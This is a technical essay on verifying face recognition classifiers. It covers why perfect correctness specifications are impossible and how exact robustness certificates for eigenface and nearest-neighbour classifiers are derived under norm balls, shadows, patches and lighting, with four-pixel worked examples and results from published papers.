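A proof about a program needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, a 2025 position paper by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes a specification as a set of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. When we certified the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$, the precondition was that no pixel differs from the probe by more than 0.1, and the postcondition was that the answer is A. A program can check whether an image meets that precondition using only the image's four pixel values.

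For the claim that the classifier never gets A wrong, the postcondition is again that the answer is A. The precondition is that the image is a photograph of A, which depends on who stood in front of the camera and so cannot be stated as a condition on four numbers. Even a panel of human judges could not supply the missing definition, because a photograph in which every observer sees A may still be of B. Handwriting is different, since it makes little sense to insist that a mark everyone reads as a 3 is really a 5.

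One way to turn the precondition into a set of images is to model the camera. Let $Q(p, s)$ be the image that person $p$ produces in conditions $s$, which include the lamps, the pose and anything covering the face. Let $S$ be the set of conditions that the claim allows. A classifier $f$ never misclassifies if

$$f(Q(p, s)) = p \quad \text{for every person } p \text{ and every } s \in S.$$

If A and B can produce the same image, so that $Q(A, s) = Q(B, t)$ for some allowed $s$ and $t$, then $f$ would have to return both names for that image, which no function can do, however it is trained. If no two people can produce the same image, a perfect $f$ exists, because it can map each image to the only person who could have produced it. So the claim can be true only if $S$ is narrow enough that no two people share an image.

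### Images that two people can both produce

Suppose that shadows can multiply each pixel's brightness by its own factor between 0 and 1. The factors $(1/4, 2/3, 1, 1)$ turn A's photograph $(0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ into $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. The factors $(1, 1, 2/3, 1/4)$ turn B's photograph $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$ into the same image. Any name a classifier gives this image is wrong for at least one of the two people.

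The four-pixel rule happens to give this image a score of exactly zero, but it can still misclassify others. Any image with no pixel brighter than these could also come from either person, and such images make up a sixth, by volume, of all the images that A can produce in this way. One of them, $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, scores 0.5, so the classifier answers A even if the image shows B in deep shadow.

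Coverings create shared images even more easily. Suppose a covering can hide any two of the four pixels and can carry any pattern. Covering A's two middle pixels with a print of B's gives the image $(0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2)$, and so does covering B's two outer pixels with a print of A's. This image scores 1.6, so the classifier labels it A in both cases. The same construction works for any two people and any number of pixels, as long as a covering can hide half of the image. Printed half-masks are rare, but a plain bag over the whole head also makes two people's images identical.

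We can try to exclude the shared images by limiting how dark shadows can be. If every shadow leaves at least a fraction $k$ of the light, then A's first pixel is never below $0.8k$, and B's is never above 0.2. If $k$ is above 1/4, these ranges don't overlap, so a rule that answers A whenever $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, and B otherwise, is always right. If $k$ is 1/4 or less, both people can produce $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, so no rule is always right. But requiring $k$ to be above 1/4 excludes some real photographs, because a hat brim in direct sun can block more than three quarters of the light.

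How much we have to leave out depends on how similar the people are. Suppose A has an identical twin whose photograph is $(0.78, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$. The two can produce the same image unless every shadow leaves more than 97.5% of the light ($0.78/0.8$). Real twins differ in more than one pixel, but a slight change in lighting or expression can easily alter an image more than those differences do. Even if the gallery labels both twins correctly, the classifier cannot determine which one a probe shows when either could have produced it.

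A single misclassified image disproves the claim that a classifier never misclassifies, even if the image is contrived. If such images are rare, they hardly affect the error rate, so a claim about the error rate could still be true. A faster verifier or a cleverer proof might settle an unproved conjecture, but neither can prove a claim that already has a counterexample.

### Functions that have to work for every object

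It is perhaps no surprise that two people can look the same in an image of only four pixels. Larger images contain more information, but there are general results for them too. Moses and Ullman proved one of the earliest in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* (1992). They call a recognition function consistent if it gives the same value for every image of the same object. They proved that a function which is consistent for all possible objects, seen from all directions, gives the same value for every image, so it cannot tell any two objects apart.

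In their proof, an object is a finite set of points in space, and an image shows where those points appear to a distant viewer. If two objects share an image, a consistent function must give both the same value. An object can be turned into any other with the same number of points by moving its points, one at a time, to the other's positions. Each new object shares an image with the previous one, because a viewer looking along the line between the moved point's old and new positions sees both in the same place. The function's value therefore stays the same throughout. Objects with different numbers of points can also share an image, because one point can hide behind another.

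Moses and Ullman show that the function must still be constant even if it can be wrong about each object from up to about 14% of viewing directions, provided that the bad directions are similar for similar objects. The theorem also holds if the function only has to work for objects close to a typical one, which is how they suggest modelling the class of faces. When they added brightness and required consistency under changes of both lighting and viewpoint, they again found only constant functions.

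They found an exception for perfectly symmetric objects. If both halves are visible, the distances between matching points on the left and right keep the same ratios from every direction. On a perfectly symmetric face, for example, the ratio of the distance between the eyes to the width of the mouth would not change as the head turns. A consistent function can use only those ratios. Real faces are slightly asymmetric, and once the class includes every small departure from symmetry, the result for objects close to a typical one applies again.

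The theorem concerns functions that stay the same whichever objects the system has to recognize. A modern face embedding network is such a function, since engineers usually train it once and then use it for people who were not in the training data. It makes little difference that one person's embeddings only have to be close together, not identical. If every possible person's embeddings formed a separate cluster, a function that returned each image's cluster would be consistent, and the theorem rules out such a function.

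The theorem proves that no embedding can keep the faces of "every possible person" apart from every angle. It does not prove that any two living people share an image, because the chain between two faces passes through many intermediate ones, and most of those may belong to nobody.

*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion about lighting without a chain of objects. It considers the simplest case, a matte surface lit by one distant lamp, and ignores light that bounces from one part of the surface to another. For any two images whose brightness is positive and varies smoothly, and almost any two lamp directions, it proves that there is a single object that produces the first image under the first lamp and the second image under the second. As the paper notes, the result would be obvious if any lighting were allowed, because a film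 projector can throw any picture onto any object that reflects light.

The proof starts from the formula for a matte surface. Let $\alpha$ be the share of light that a point reflects, $n$ the unit vector perpendicular to the surface there, and $s$ and $l$ the vectors pointing towards the two lamps. The brightness of the point in the two images is

$$I = \alpha\, s \cdot n, \qquad J = \alpha\, l \cdot n.$$

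Multiplying the first equation by $l \cdot n$ and the second by $s \cdot n$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $(I\,l - J\,s) \cdot n = 0$. This equation does not contain $\alpha$ and limits only the slope of the surface. Chen and colleagues show that it always has a solution, which they build curve by curve. They then calculate $\alpha$ from either image, and choose the starting heights so that no part of the surface casts a shadow on another.

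The four-pixel photographs make this concrete. Arrange the pixels in a row, and let the first lamp shine from the left, at right angles to the camera's line of sight, and the second from the camera itself. If the surface rises towards the camera from left to right with slope $g$, the equations give $g = I/J$ and $\alpha = \sqrt{I^2 + J^2}$. Taking A's photograph for $I$ and B's for $J$ gives:

| Pixel | Brightness under the side lamp (A's photograph) | Brightness under the front lamp (B's photograph) | Slope | Share of light reflected |
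|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

A craftsman could build this object from four strips of painted card. It looks exactly like A's photograph when lit from the side and exactly like B's when lit from the front. A function whose value doesn't depend on lighting for any matte object must therefore give the two photographs the same value. Since the construction works for any pair of images, the function is constant. The theorem still holds for continuous functions if light also bounces between parts of the surface, because the bounced light is negligible when the object is dark and the lamp is strong.

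The object in the table is a ramp, which looks nothing like a head. A classifier that can assume it is seeing real faces has more information than the theorem allows. Chen and colleagues then looked for a measurement that changes little with the light, and chose the direction in which brightness changes fastest at each pixel. They tested it on 450 photographs of ten people under 45 lamp positions. With the lamp 50 to 77 degrees away from the camera's axis, eigenfaces gave the wrong name 69.3% of the time and the new method 1.4%, although the new method had only one training photograph per person. The theorem rules out a perfect method for all matte objects, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for ten real faces.

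### Why a larger norm ball does not help

If nobody can define "all images of A", an alternative is to start from one photograph of A and include every image within a fixed distance of it. This set is called a norm ball, and the certificate for the probe covered one. One might hope to enlarge the ball until it includes A in every shadow and pair of glasses.

This fails in the four-pixel example. Measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, and consider the ball of radius 0.2 around A's photograph. A's score is 2 and can fall by at most $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$, so the classifier provably outputs A throughout the ball. But the ball contains $(0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4)$, which is B's photograph under the side lamp from the previous section. It doesn't contain $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, which is A in an even shadow at half brightness, 0.4 away. Any ball around A's photograph large enough to include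 the shadowed image of A would also include this photograph of B.

The same can happen with larger images. Suppose sunglasses darken a tenth of the pixels in a 112 by 112 image by 0.5 each. The Euclidean distance between the photographs with and without sunglasses is then about 17.7. If another person's photograph differs from the one without sunglasses by 0.15 at every pixel, the distance between them is 16.8. A Euclidean ball centered on the photograph without sunglasses and large enough to include the one with them would also include the other person's photograph.

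Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that real certificates have this problem. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. One published network was proven to keep giving the correct test label for 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, the researchers searched for a similar-looking image of a different digit, shifting, rotating or resizing it to match. They then changed the original's pixels, within the 0.4 limit, to make it look more like that image. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. They mixed the altered images with ordinary digits and showed them to 40 people.

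At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones. The network usually kept its old answer, as the proof guaranteed. On the 100 automatic images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

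The proof is mathematically correct. The 87% is a certified accuracy, which researchers calculate by assuming that every image in the ball has the same true label as the one at its centre. At a radius of 0.4, this assumption is often false for digits. Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake, because the test set contains neat, centred digits and hardly any of the images in between.

A smaller radius would avoid many of these errors, and for faces, any change of identity within a small enough ball may not matter in practice. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on images altered so that people saw a different digit. They agreed with people less often, and agreement fell further the more a network ignored small changes.

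Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that would solve the problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a distance would have to place every image of A closer to A's photograph than any image of B, and do the same for everyone else. Given this distance, a program could store one photograph of each person, return the name of the nearest, and always be right. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same name and 1 if it does not. The proof also relies on every image having only one correct label, which need not be true of faces, as the shadows in the four-pixel example showed.

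A ball that contains images with a different true label can also make a classifier look worse than it is. When a verifier fails to prove that an answer is stable, it may report a counterexample, an image in the ball that the classifier labels differently. If that image now shows something else, the different label may be correct. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tried to count how often this happens. They ran a leading verifier on networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In place of an expert, they used a group of other networks and accepted any label that about 30% of the group agreed on.

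Across all the networks tested, the group accepted 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for colour photographs (3.4%). The researchers then checked the results for one network of each kind by hand and found that the group had accepted some wrong answers and rejected some acceptable ones. Their corrected counts give 79 acceptable answers out of 695 for digits, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%), and 35 out of 615 for photographs, or 5.7%. So roughly nine out of ten reported failures on digits were genuine. The study did not include faces, for which a human checker would have to judge identity from the altered pixels.

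Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification to allow any label that the group had accepted for the original image, and had the verifier search only for other labels. For the digit network they had checked by hand, the share of the verifier's reports that were unjustified fell to 3.2%. But the specification now depends on the labels given by nine other networks. If those networks all make the same mistake, a classifier that repeats it meets the specification.

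### Two ways to narrow the claim

A more promising reply is to state the limits in the precondition. The engineers list the people in the gallery, describe the lighting and coverings they expect, and prove that the classifier is always right within those limits. Moses and Ullman's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns functions that must work for every object. They note that a function designed for a known set of objects can be consistent and still distinguish those objects.

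The four-pixel classifier has a guarantee of this sort. Suppose that every probe shows A or B, and that shadows leave at least a fraction $k$ of the light at each pixel. In the worst case for A, the first two pixels are as dark as possible and the last two are at full brightness. The score is then

$$3(0.8k) + 0.6k - 0.4 - 3(0.2) = 3k - 1,$$

which is positive when $k$ is above 1/3. The worst score for B is $1 - 3k$, which is then negative. So if shadows always leave more than a third of the light, the classifier is always right about who is in the photograph. This is a proof of correctness, which a certificate for a single probe cannot provide.

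With this precondition, the proof no longer applies to strangers, deeper shadows or the side lamp, which brightens some pixels as well as darkening others. The program also can't confirm from the probe that the precondition holds, because an image that B produces under an excluded lamp may be identical to one that A produces under an allowed lamp. Someone therefore has to check the lamps and control who reaches the camera. The program could abstain on images that two people might have produced, but it can only recognize those images if its model of the lighting is right.

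The guarantee also depends on everyone enrolled in the system. If A's twin enrols, no rule can tell all three people apart unless shadows leave more than 97.5% of the light. Adding a person can never make this limit less strict. We can therefore infer little from a proof for ten employees about the same system with ten thousand, even if the lamps stay the same.

The other reply is to let a computer learn the definition that nobody can write down. A generative model is a network that produces images. Suppose it takes a person $p$ and a list of numbers $z$ describing the lighting, pose and accessories, and returns an image $G(p, z)$. The specification then becomes

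$$f(G(p, z)) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every allowed } z.$$

Because $f$ and $G$ are both networks, a verifier can in principle treat them as one program. Dolcetti and colleagues cite several projects that use generative models in verification, including one whose guarantee covers the range of images such a model can produce. Such a proof covers far more realistic changes than a norm ball does, and it covers infinitely many images without anyone having to collect them.

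This approach gives up the direct connection to photographs. The proof is about images that the generator $G$ produces, and it applies to a real photograph only if $G$ can reproduce that photograph and attach the right name to it. Engineers can test this on a sample, but they are then measuring an error rate again, this time for the generator.

Even a perfect generator would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that $G$ could produce every possible photograph of each person and no others. If two people shared an image, no classifier could meet the specification. If no two people did, a program could recognize the person in any of these photographs by searching for the $p$ and $z$ that reproduce it and returning $p$. Building such a generator is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect classifier, if we ignore the computation the search requires. Real generators learn from a limited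 collection of photographs. If nobody in that collection wears a scarf, the generator may never produce a face in a scarf, and the proof can succeed without covering any such faces.

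## An exact robustness certificate for an eigenface classifier

It is hard to define which images a guarantee about faces should cover. But given an exact set, such as a norm ball or every image with a patch over part of the face, an eigenface classifier is unusually easy to check. The same task is NP-hard for deep networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that difficult cases often remain infeasible in practice.

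### Flat boundaries between people

Let the columns of the matrix $U$ be the eigenfaces, so that a probe $x$ has weights $w = U^{T}(x - m)$. The probe is nearer to person $i$'s gallery vector than to person $j$'s when $\lVert w - g_i \rVert^2 < \lVert w - g_j \rVert^2$. Both sides contain $\lVert w \rVert^2$, which cancels when we expand them, leaving

$$2\,(g_i - g_j)^{T} w > \lVert g_i \rVert^2 - \lVert g_j \rVert^2.$$

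Substituting the formula for $w$ turns this into a condition on the pixels:

$$a_{ij}^{T} x > b_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = U(g_i - g_j), \qquad b_{ij} = a_{ij}^{T} m + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert g_i \rVert^2 - \lVert g_j \rVert^2\right).$$

The vector $a_{ij}$ has one entry per pixel, so this is a linear inequality, and the images where its two sides are equal form a flat surface. The program names person $i$ when this inequality holds for every other person $j$. Each person's region is therefore a convex shape with flat boundaries, in a space with one dimension per pixel. In the four-pixel example, $a_{AB}$ is $(0.6, 0.2, -0.2, -0.6)$ and $b_{AB}$ is zero, which is the usual rule divided by five.

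The squares cancel only because the program measures Euclidean distance. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) studied programs that compare an image with stored examples, several of which may share a name. They found efficient exact methods for programs that use Euclidean distance, under each of the three usual ways of measuring a change to the image. If the program instead uses the sum of the pixel differences or the largest pixel difference, the exact computation is NP-hard for five of the six combinations of distance and measure of change.

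To find the certified radius, let $h_{ij}$ be the margin by which the probe satisfies the inequality:

$$h_{ij} = a_{ij}^{T} x - b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert w - g_j \rVert^2 - \lVert w - g_i \rVert^2\right).$$

A change to the image has to use up this margin before $j$ can win. A change of Euclidean length $r$ can reduce it by at most $r \lVert a_{ij} \rVert_2$, which happens when the change points directly against $a_{ij}$. If instead each pixel may change by up to $r$, the largest reduction is $r \lVert a_{ij} \rVert_1$, where $\lVert a_{ij} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The two certified radii are therefore

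$$r_2 = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{\lVert w - g_j \rVert^2 - \lVert w - g_i \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert}, \qquad r_\infty = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{h_{ij}}{\lVert a_{ij} \rVert_1}.$$

The first formula uses the fact that $a_{ij}$ and $g_i - g_j$ have the same length, because the eigenfaces are perpendicular and have length one. Both radii are exact if we ignore the limits on brightness, since a slightly larger change in the worst direction alters the answer. The Euclidean radius needs one short calculation for each other person, so it takes about as much computation as recognizing the face.

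The probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ scores 1.4. Its radius is $1.4/\sqrt{20} = 0.313$ in Euclidean distance and $1.4/8 = 0.175$ when measured by the largest change to any pixel. The worst change at the Euclidean radius produces the image $(0.49, 0.53, 0.47, 0.51)$, and the worst change at the per-pixel radius produces $(0.525, 0.425, 0.575, 0.475)$, both of which score exactly zero.

The two radii are similar here only because there are four pixels. In a 128 by 128 image, the second can be up to 128 times smaller than the first. A Euclidean radius of 2 could then correspond to a change of only 0.016 per pixel, or about four of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey-scale file.

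These formulas also include images with pixels darker than black or brighter than white. The image $(0.8, 0, 1, 0)$ also scores 1.4, but the worst change would take its second pixel to $-0.07$ and its third to 1.07. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, only the first and fourth pixels can help flip the answer, and the exact radii rise to 0.330 and 0.233. Voráček and Hein were the first to include these limits in certificates for such classifiers. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this raised the average lower bound on the Euclidean radius from 1.86 to 1.96, compared with an exact average of 1.99.

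### Several photographs of each person

Turk and Pentland averaged each person's photographs into one gallery vector. A program could instead store a vector for every photograph and return the name on the nearest one, which would help if A looks very different with and without a beard. A's region then consists of several convex pieces. The program returns B for a changed image only if the image is nearer to some photograph of B than to any photograph of A.

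Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, gave the first algorithm that computes the smallest such change exactly. It treats each stored photograph $j$ of another person separately and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_{ij}^{T}(x + \delta) \le b_{ij} \ \text{ for every photograph } i \text{ of A.}$$

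This is a convex quadratic program for finding the shortest change that reaches a region with flat sides. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The answer is the shortest of the changes found for the different $j$. If the limit is on the change to each pixel, the programs become linear and can also be solved in polynomial time.

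The shortest successful change may end where several boundaries meet, so measuring the distance to each boundary separately is not enough. The number of these meeting places can grow exponentially, but a quadratic program does not have to list them. Wang and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim that the shortest change always lies on the straight line to another class's stored image. The image $(0.8, 0, 1, 0)$ is a counterexample, because changing the answer takes a move of 0.473 towards B's photograph but only 0.330 in another direction.

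Each quadratic program has a companion, called its dual, that produces certificates. Choose a weight $c_i \ge 0$ for each photograph of A, multiply the corresponding inequality by it, and add up the results. Any change that satisfies all the inequalities also satisfies their sum, which describes a single flat boundary. Its length must therefore be at least the distance to that boundary:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \ge \frac{\sum_i c_i h_{ij}}{\left\lVert \sum_i c_i a_{ij} \right\rVert}.$$

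Every choice of non-negative weights gives a valid lower bound, and the best choice gives the exact minimum. A solver can therefore stop early and still provide a certificate, as long as it supplies weights for every photograph $j$ of another person. Someone who doesn't trust the solver can check the weights with a little arithmetic.

The four-pixel example has one photograph per person and doesn't need this method. Suppose instead that a system with two eigenfaces stores two photographs of A, with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and one of B, with weights $(0, 2)$. The probe's weights are $(0, 0)$, so the answer is A. If a change moves them to $(p, q)$, B is at least as near as both photographs of A when

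$$4q - 2p \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 4q + 2p \ge 3.$$

Each boundary is $3/\sqrt{20} = 0.671$ from the probe, but at the nearest point on either one, the other photograph of A is still nearer than B's. Adding the two inequalities gives $8q \ge 6$, so no change shorter than 0.75 can succeed. The point $(0, 0.75)$ satisfies both inequalities, so 0.75 is exact.

The 0.671 in this example comes from giving all the weight to one photograph of A. Doing the same in general gives Wang and colleagues' closed-form bound, which requires no solver. In its original form it compares raw pixels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, extended it to distances measured after any linear transformation of the image. Projection onto eigenfaces is one such transformation, and for it the bound becomes

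$$\min_{j}\ \max_{i}\ \frac{\max\left(\lVert w - g_j \rVert^2 - \lVert w - g_i \rVert^2,\ 0\right)}{2\,\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert},$$

where $i$ runs over A's photographs and $j$ over everyone else's. With one photograph of each person, this is the exact radius $r_2$ from before.

Eigenfaces are reported to work better with the Mahalanobis distance, according to lecture notes from the University of Nevada, Reno. This distance divides each squared difference in weights by the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The 2020 extension also covers it. The numerator then uses squared Mahalanobis distances, and the denominator becomes $2\sqrt{\sum_k (g_{ik} - g_{jk})^2/\lambda_k^2}$.

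Rescaling can make a classifier more fragile while barely changing its ordinary test results. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, plain Euclidean distance gave an error rate of 3.3%, and a learned linear transformation called LMNN gave 3.2%. When an adversary could change each digit by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the error rates rose to 11.2% for plain Euclidean distance and 64.1% for LMNN.

### Results on digits and clothing

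In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. For 100 correctly classified digits, the shortest change that altered the answer averaged 1.491 in length, and the closed-form bound averaged 1.370. For clothing, the averages were 1.128 and 1.073. Each digit led to about 54,000 quadratic programs, but the simple bounds ruled out all but two or three, and the calculation took under two seconds per digit.

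They also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a small neural network when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The table shows error rates in percent:

| Images and classifier | Unaltered images | Errors an attack could cause | Errors the verifier could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, nearest neighbour | 3.41 | 27.06 | 27.06 |
| Digits, neural network | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
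| Clothing, nearest neighbour | 23.47 | 78.25 | 78.25 |
| Clothing, neural network | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |

The last two columns agree for the nearest-neighbour classifier because the method is exact. For the network, the true figure lies between the two. On clothing, the exact calculation mainly proves that the nearest-neighbour classifier is fragile.

The comparison is now outdated. The network was basic and apparently not trained to resist such changes. Three years later, Voráček and Hein listed two networks with a certified accuracy of 93% on digits for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while their own classifier based on stored examples reached 79%. Wang and colleagues did not claim that nearest-neighbour classification was better, and they noted its high error rate on colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. None of these experiments used faces.

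An exact method can also show that an earlier result understated a classifier's robustness. One group had certified 34.4% of digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 for a classifier based on stored examples. Voráček and Hein calculated that the true figure for the same classifier was 67.1%.

Computing an exact certificate becomes impractical if the program takes a vote among several nearest photographs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of voters. A version of the closed-form bound still works, but it can be loose. With 11 voters and a Euclidean radius of 1, the bound failed to certify 36.0% of digits in the 2020 paper, although an attack succeeded on only 10.4%.

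### Shadows and coverings on the four-pixel face

A norm ball allows for the worst possible change of a given size, and most shadows are less harmful than that. Suppose a shadow multiplies the brightness of the left two pixels of $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ by a factor $s$. The score becomes

$$s\,(3 \times 0.7 + 0.6) - 0.4 - 3 \times 0.3 = 2.7s - 1.3,$$

so the answer changes only when $s$ falls below 0.481. At $s = 0.6$ the image is $(0.42, 0.36, 0.4, 0.3)$, which scores 0.32 and is still A. The shadow has changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.369 and its first pixel by 0.28. It therefore lies outside both certified balls, but it is harmless. A shadow on the right two pixels raises the score and can never change the answer.

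One calculation covers every strength of shadow because the score is linear in $s$. If the answer is A at full brightness and at the darkest setting, it is A in between. The same calculation covers shadows that darken each pixel by a different amount. The worst of these again darkens only the left half, so the answer stays A under any shadow that leaves at least 48.2% of the light at every pixel. Real lighting changes images of a face in more complicated ways, but the images of one matte face under all possible lighting also form a set with a simple geometry.

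Coverings are just as easy to check. Suppose an object hides one pixel of the probe and replaces it with an unknown brightness $v$ between 0 and 1:

| Covered pixel | Score | Lowest possible score | When the answer becomes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3v - 0.7$ | $-0.7$ | $v$ below 0.233 |
| 2 | $v + 0.8$ | 0.8 | Never |
| 3 | $1.8 - v$ | 0.8 | Never |
| 4 | $2.3 - 3v$ | $-0.7$ | $v$ above 0.767 |

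No patch over the two inner pixels can change the answer. The worst pattern, black on the second pixel and white on the third, still leaves a score of 0.2, although it changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.849, nearly three times the certified radius. A patch over the left two pixels or the right two can lower the score to $-1.3$, so the certificate for two-pixel patches fails in two of the three positions.

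For a larger image, let $R$ be the set of pixels under the patch, and let $a_k$ be the entry of $a_{ij}$ for pixel $k$. The worst patch is black wherever $a_k$ is positive and white wherever it is negative, which leaves a margin of

$$h_{ij} - \sum_{k \in R} \left(a_k x_k - \min(a_k, 0)\right).$$

The answer is stable if this is positive for every position of the patch and every other person $j$. A 30 by 30 patch has 9,801 positions in a 128 by 128 image, so with 16 people in the gallery there are 147,015 sums to check, which a computer can do in well under a second. The result also covers every smaller object that fits under the patch, since the pixels that object leaves uncovered can keep their own values. With one gallery vector per person, the check is sound and complete. It is stricter than necessary for real scarves and sunglasses, because it allows for every pattern and they come in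 only some.

A uniform change of brightness never alters an answer in the four-pixel example. Adding the same amount to each pixel has no more effect on the score than subtracting the uniform mean face did, and dimming the whole image multiplies the score by a positive number. Eigenfaces do not have this property in general. If B's gallery photograph were slightly darker, at $(0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7)$, the same construction would give the rule

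$$7x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 - 5x_4 > 1.8$$

for the answer A. A's own photograph gives 6 on the left-hand side. If someone dims it evenly to less than 30% of its brightness, the left-hand side drops below 1.8 and the program answers B.

### Adding a threshold for strangers

A program that has to reject strangers names A only if the distance $\lVert w - g_A \rVert$ is also at most some threshold $\theta$. This adds a curved boundary to A's region. To cross it by the shortest route, the probe's weights move directly away from $g_A$, so the Euclidean radius within which the program keeps answering A becomes

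$$\min\left(r_2,\ \theta - \lVert w - g_A \rVert\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the radius for the probe falls from 0.313 to 0.166, because its weight is already 0.134 from A's. The shadow with $s = 0.6$ now changes the answer to "unknown". Changing the answer to B becomes harder, because the weight would have to come within 0.3 of B's, which takes a change of 0.460 instead of 0.313. A system that opens doors could report both radii, because a false rejection and a false identification have different consequences.

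Rejections can have certificates too. A uniformly grey image has a weight of zero and is 0.447 from both gallery vectors, so the program rejects it and will still reject it after any change shorter than 0.147. A rejected photograph of a stranger can be certified in the same way.

The check on the distance between an image and its reconstruction adds another curved boundary. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, note that images far from their reconstructions but close to a gallery vector typically cause false positives in other systems. If the distance to the reconstruction were limited to 0.2, the probe would pass, but its radius would shrink again, to 0.155. Covering its second pixel with black would also get the probe rejected, although the nearest person would still be A.

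Curved boundaries make one calculation harder. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, certifying that the program will not reject the face requires the largest distance from $g_A$ that such changes can produce. Maximizing a squared distance in this way is NP-hard in general, although it is easy with one eigenface, and for the probe with a threshold of 0.3 the exact radius is 0.093 per pixel. With more eigenfaces, a program can use an upper limit instead. A change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel moves weight $k$ by at most $\varepsilon \lVert u_k \rVert_1$, so the program will not reject the face for being too far from A if

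$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left(|w_k - g_{Ak}| + \varepsilon \lVert u_k \rVert_1\right)^2} \le \theta.$$

This test is sound but not complete, because one set of pixel changes usually can't move every weight by its maximum at once.

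## Theorems about lighting and disguise that assume a linear model of faces

The four-pixel classifier in the previous section withstood an invented shadow that darkened half the image by a single factor. With real lamps, if one alone produces the image $y_1$ and another alone produces $y_2$, both together produce $y_1 + y_2$, and doubling a lamp's power doubles the brightness of its image. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, used this to show that the images of an object under all possible lighting form a convex cone, which means that if you dim or brighten any two of them and add them together, the result is also in the set. They named this set the illumination cone.

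The theorem holds for an object of any shape and finish, even one that casts shadows on itself. The object must not move, so each pose and expression has its own cone. The camera must also record twice the light as twice the number. Overexposed pixels break this second condition, and so do most ordinary image files, which store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

### From single lamps to every mixture

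The score of a linear rule adds up in the same way as light. If $a$ is the list of coefficients and lamp $i$ shines with strength $c_i \ge 0$, then

$$a^{T}\Big(\sum_i c_i\, y_i\Big) = \sum_i c_i \left(a^{T} y_i\right).$$

If the score is positive for each lamp alone, it is positive for every mixture of them, so one check per lamp covers infinitely many images.

Suppose a lamp on the left gives A the image $(0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0)$ and a lamp on the right gives $(0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$. The rule $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$ scores these at 2.9 and $-0.6$, so the classifier gets A wrong when only the right lamp is on. With the left lamp at strength $p$ and the right one at strength $q$, the score is

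$$2.9p - 0.6q,$$

which is positive as long as the right lamp is less than 4.83 times as strong as the left. With equal lamps the image is $(0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2)$ and the score is 2.3. With the left lamp at 0.3 and the right one at 1.5, the image is $(0.39, 0.33, 0.63, 0.3)$, the score is $-0.03$ and the answer is B. Unlike the radius of a norm ball, this limit is something an electrician could check.

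Eigenface rules usually have a constant term, so the answer is A when $a^{T}x > b$. If $b$ is negative, it is still enough that no lamp has a negative score. If $b$ is positive, as in the rule $7x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 - 5x_4 > 1.8$ from the previous section, even dimming can change the answer, so the certificate also needs a lower limit on brightness. For that rule, the left lamp contributes 7.3 at full strength and the right one $-0.4$, so at strengths $p$ and $q$ the answer is A when $7.3p - 0.4q > 1.8$. If the left lamp always runs at half strength or more, and neither lamp exceeds full strength, the lowest possible score is $3.65 - 0.4 = 3.25$. This is above 1.8, so the answer is certified.

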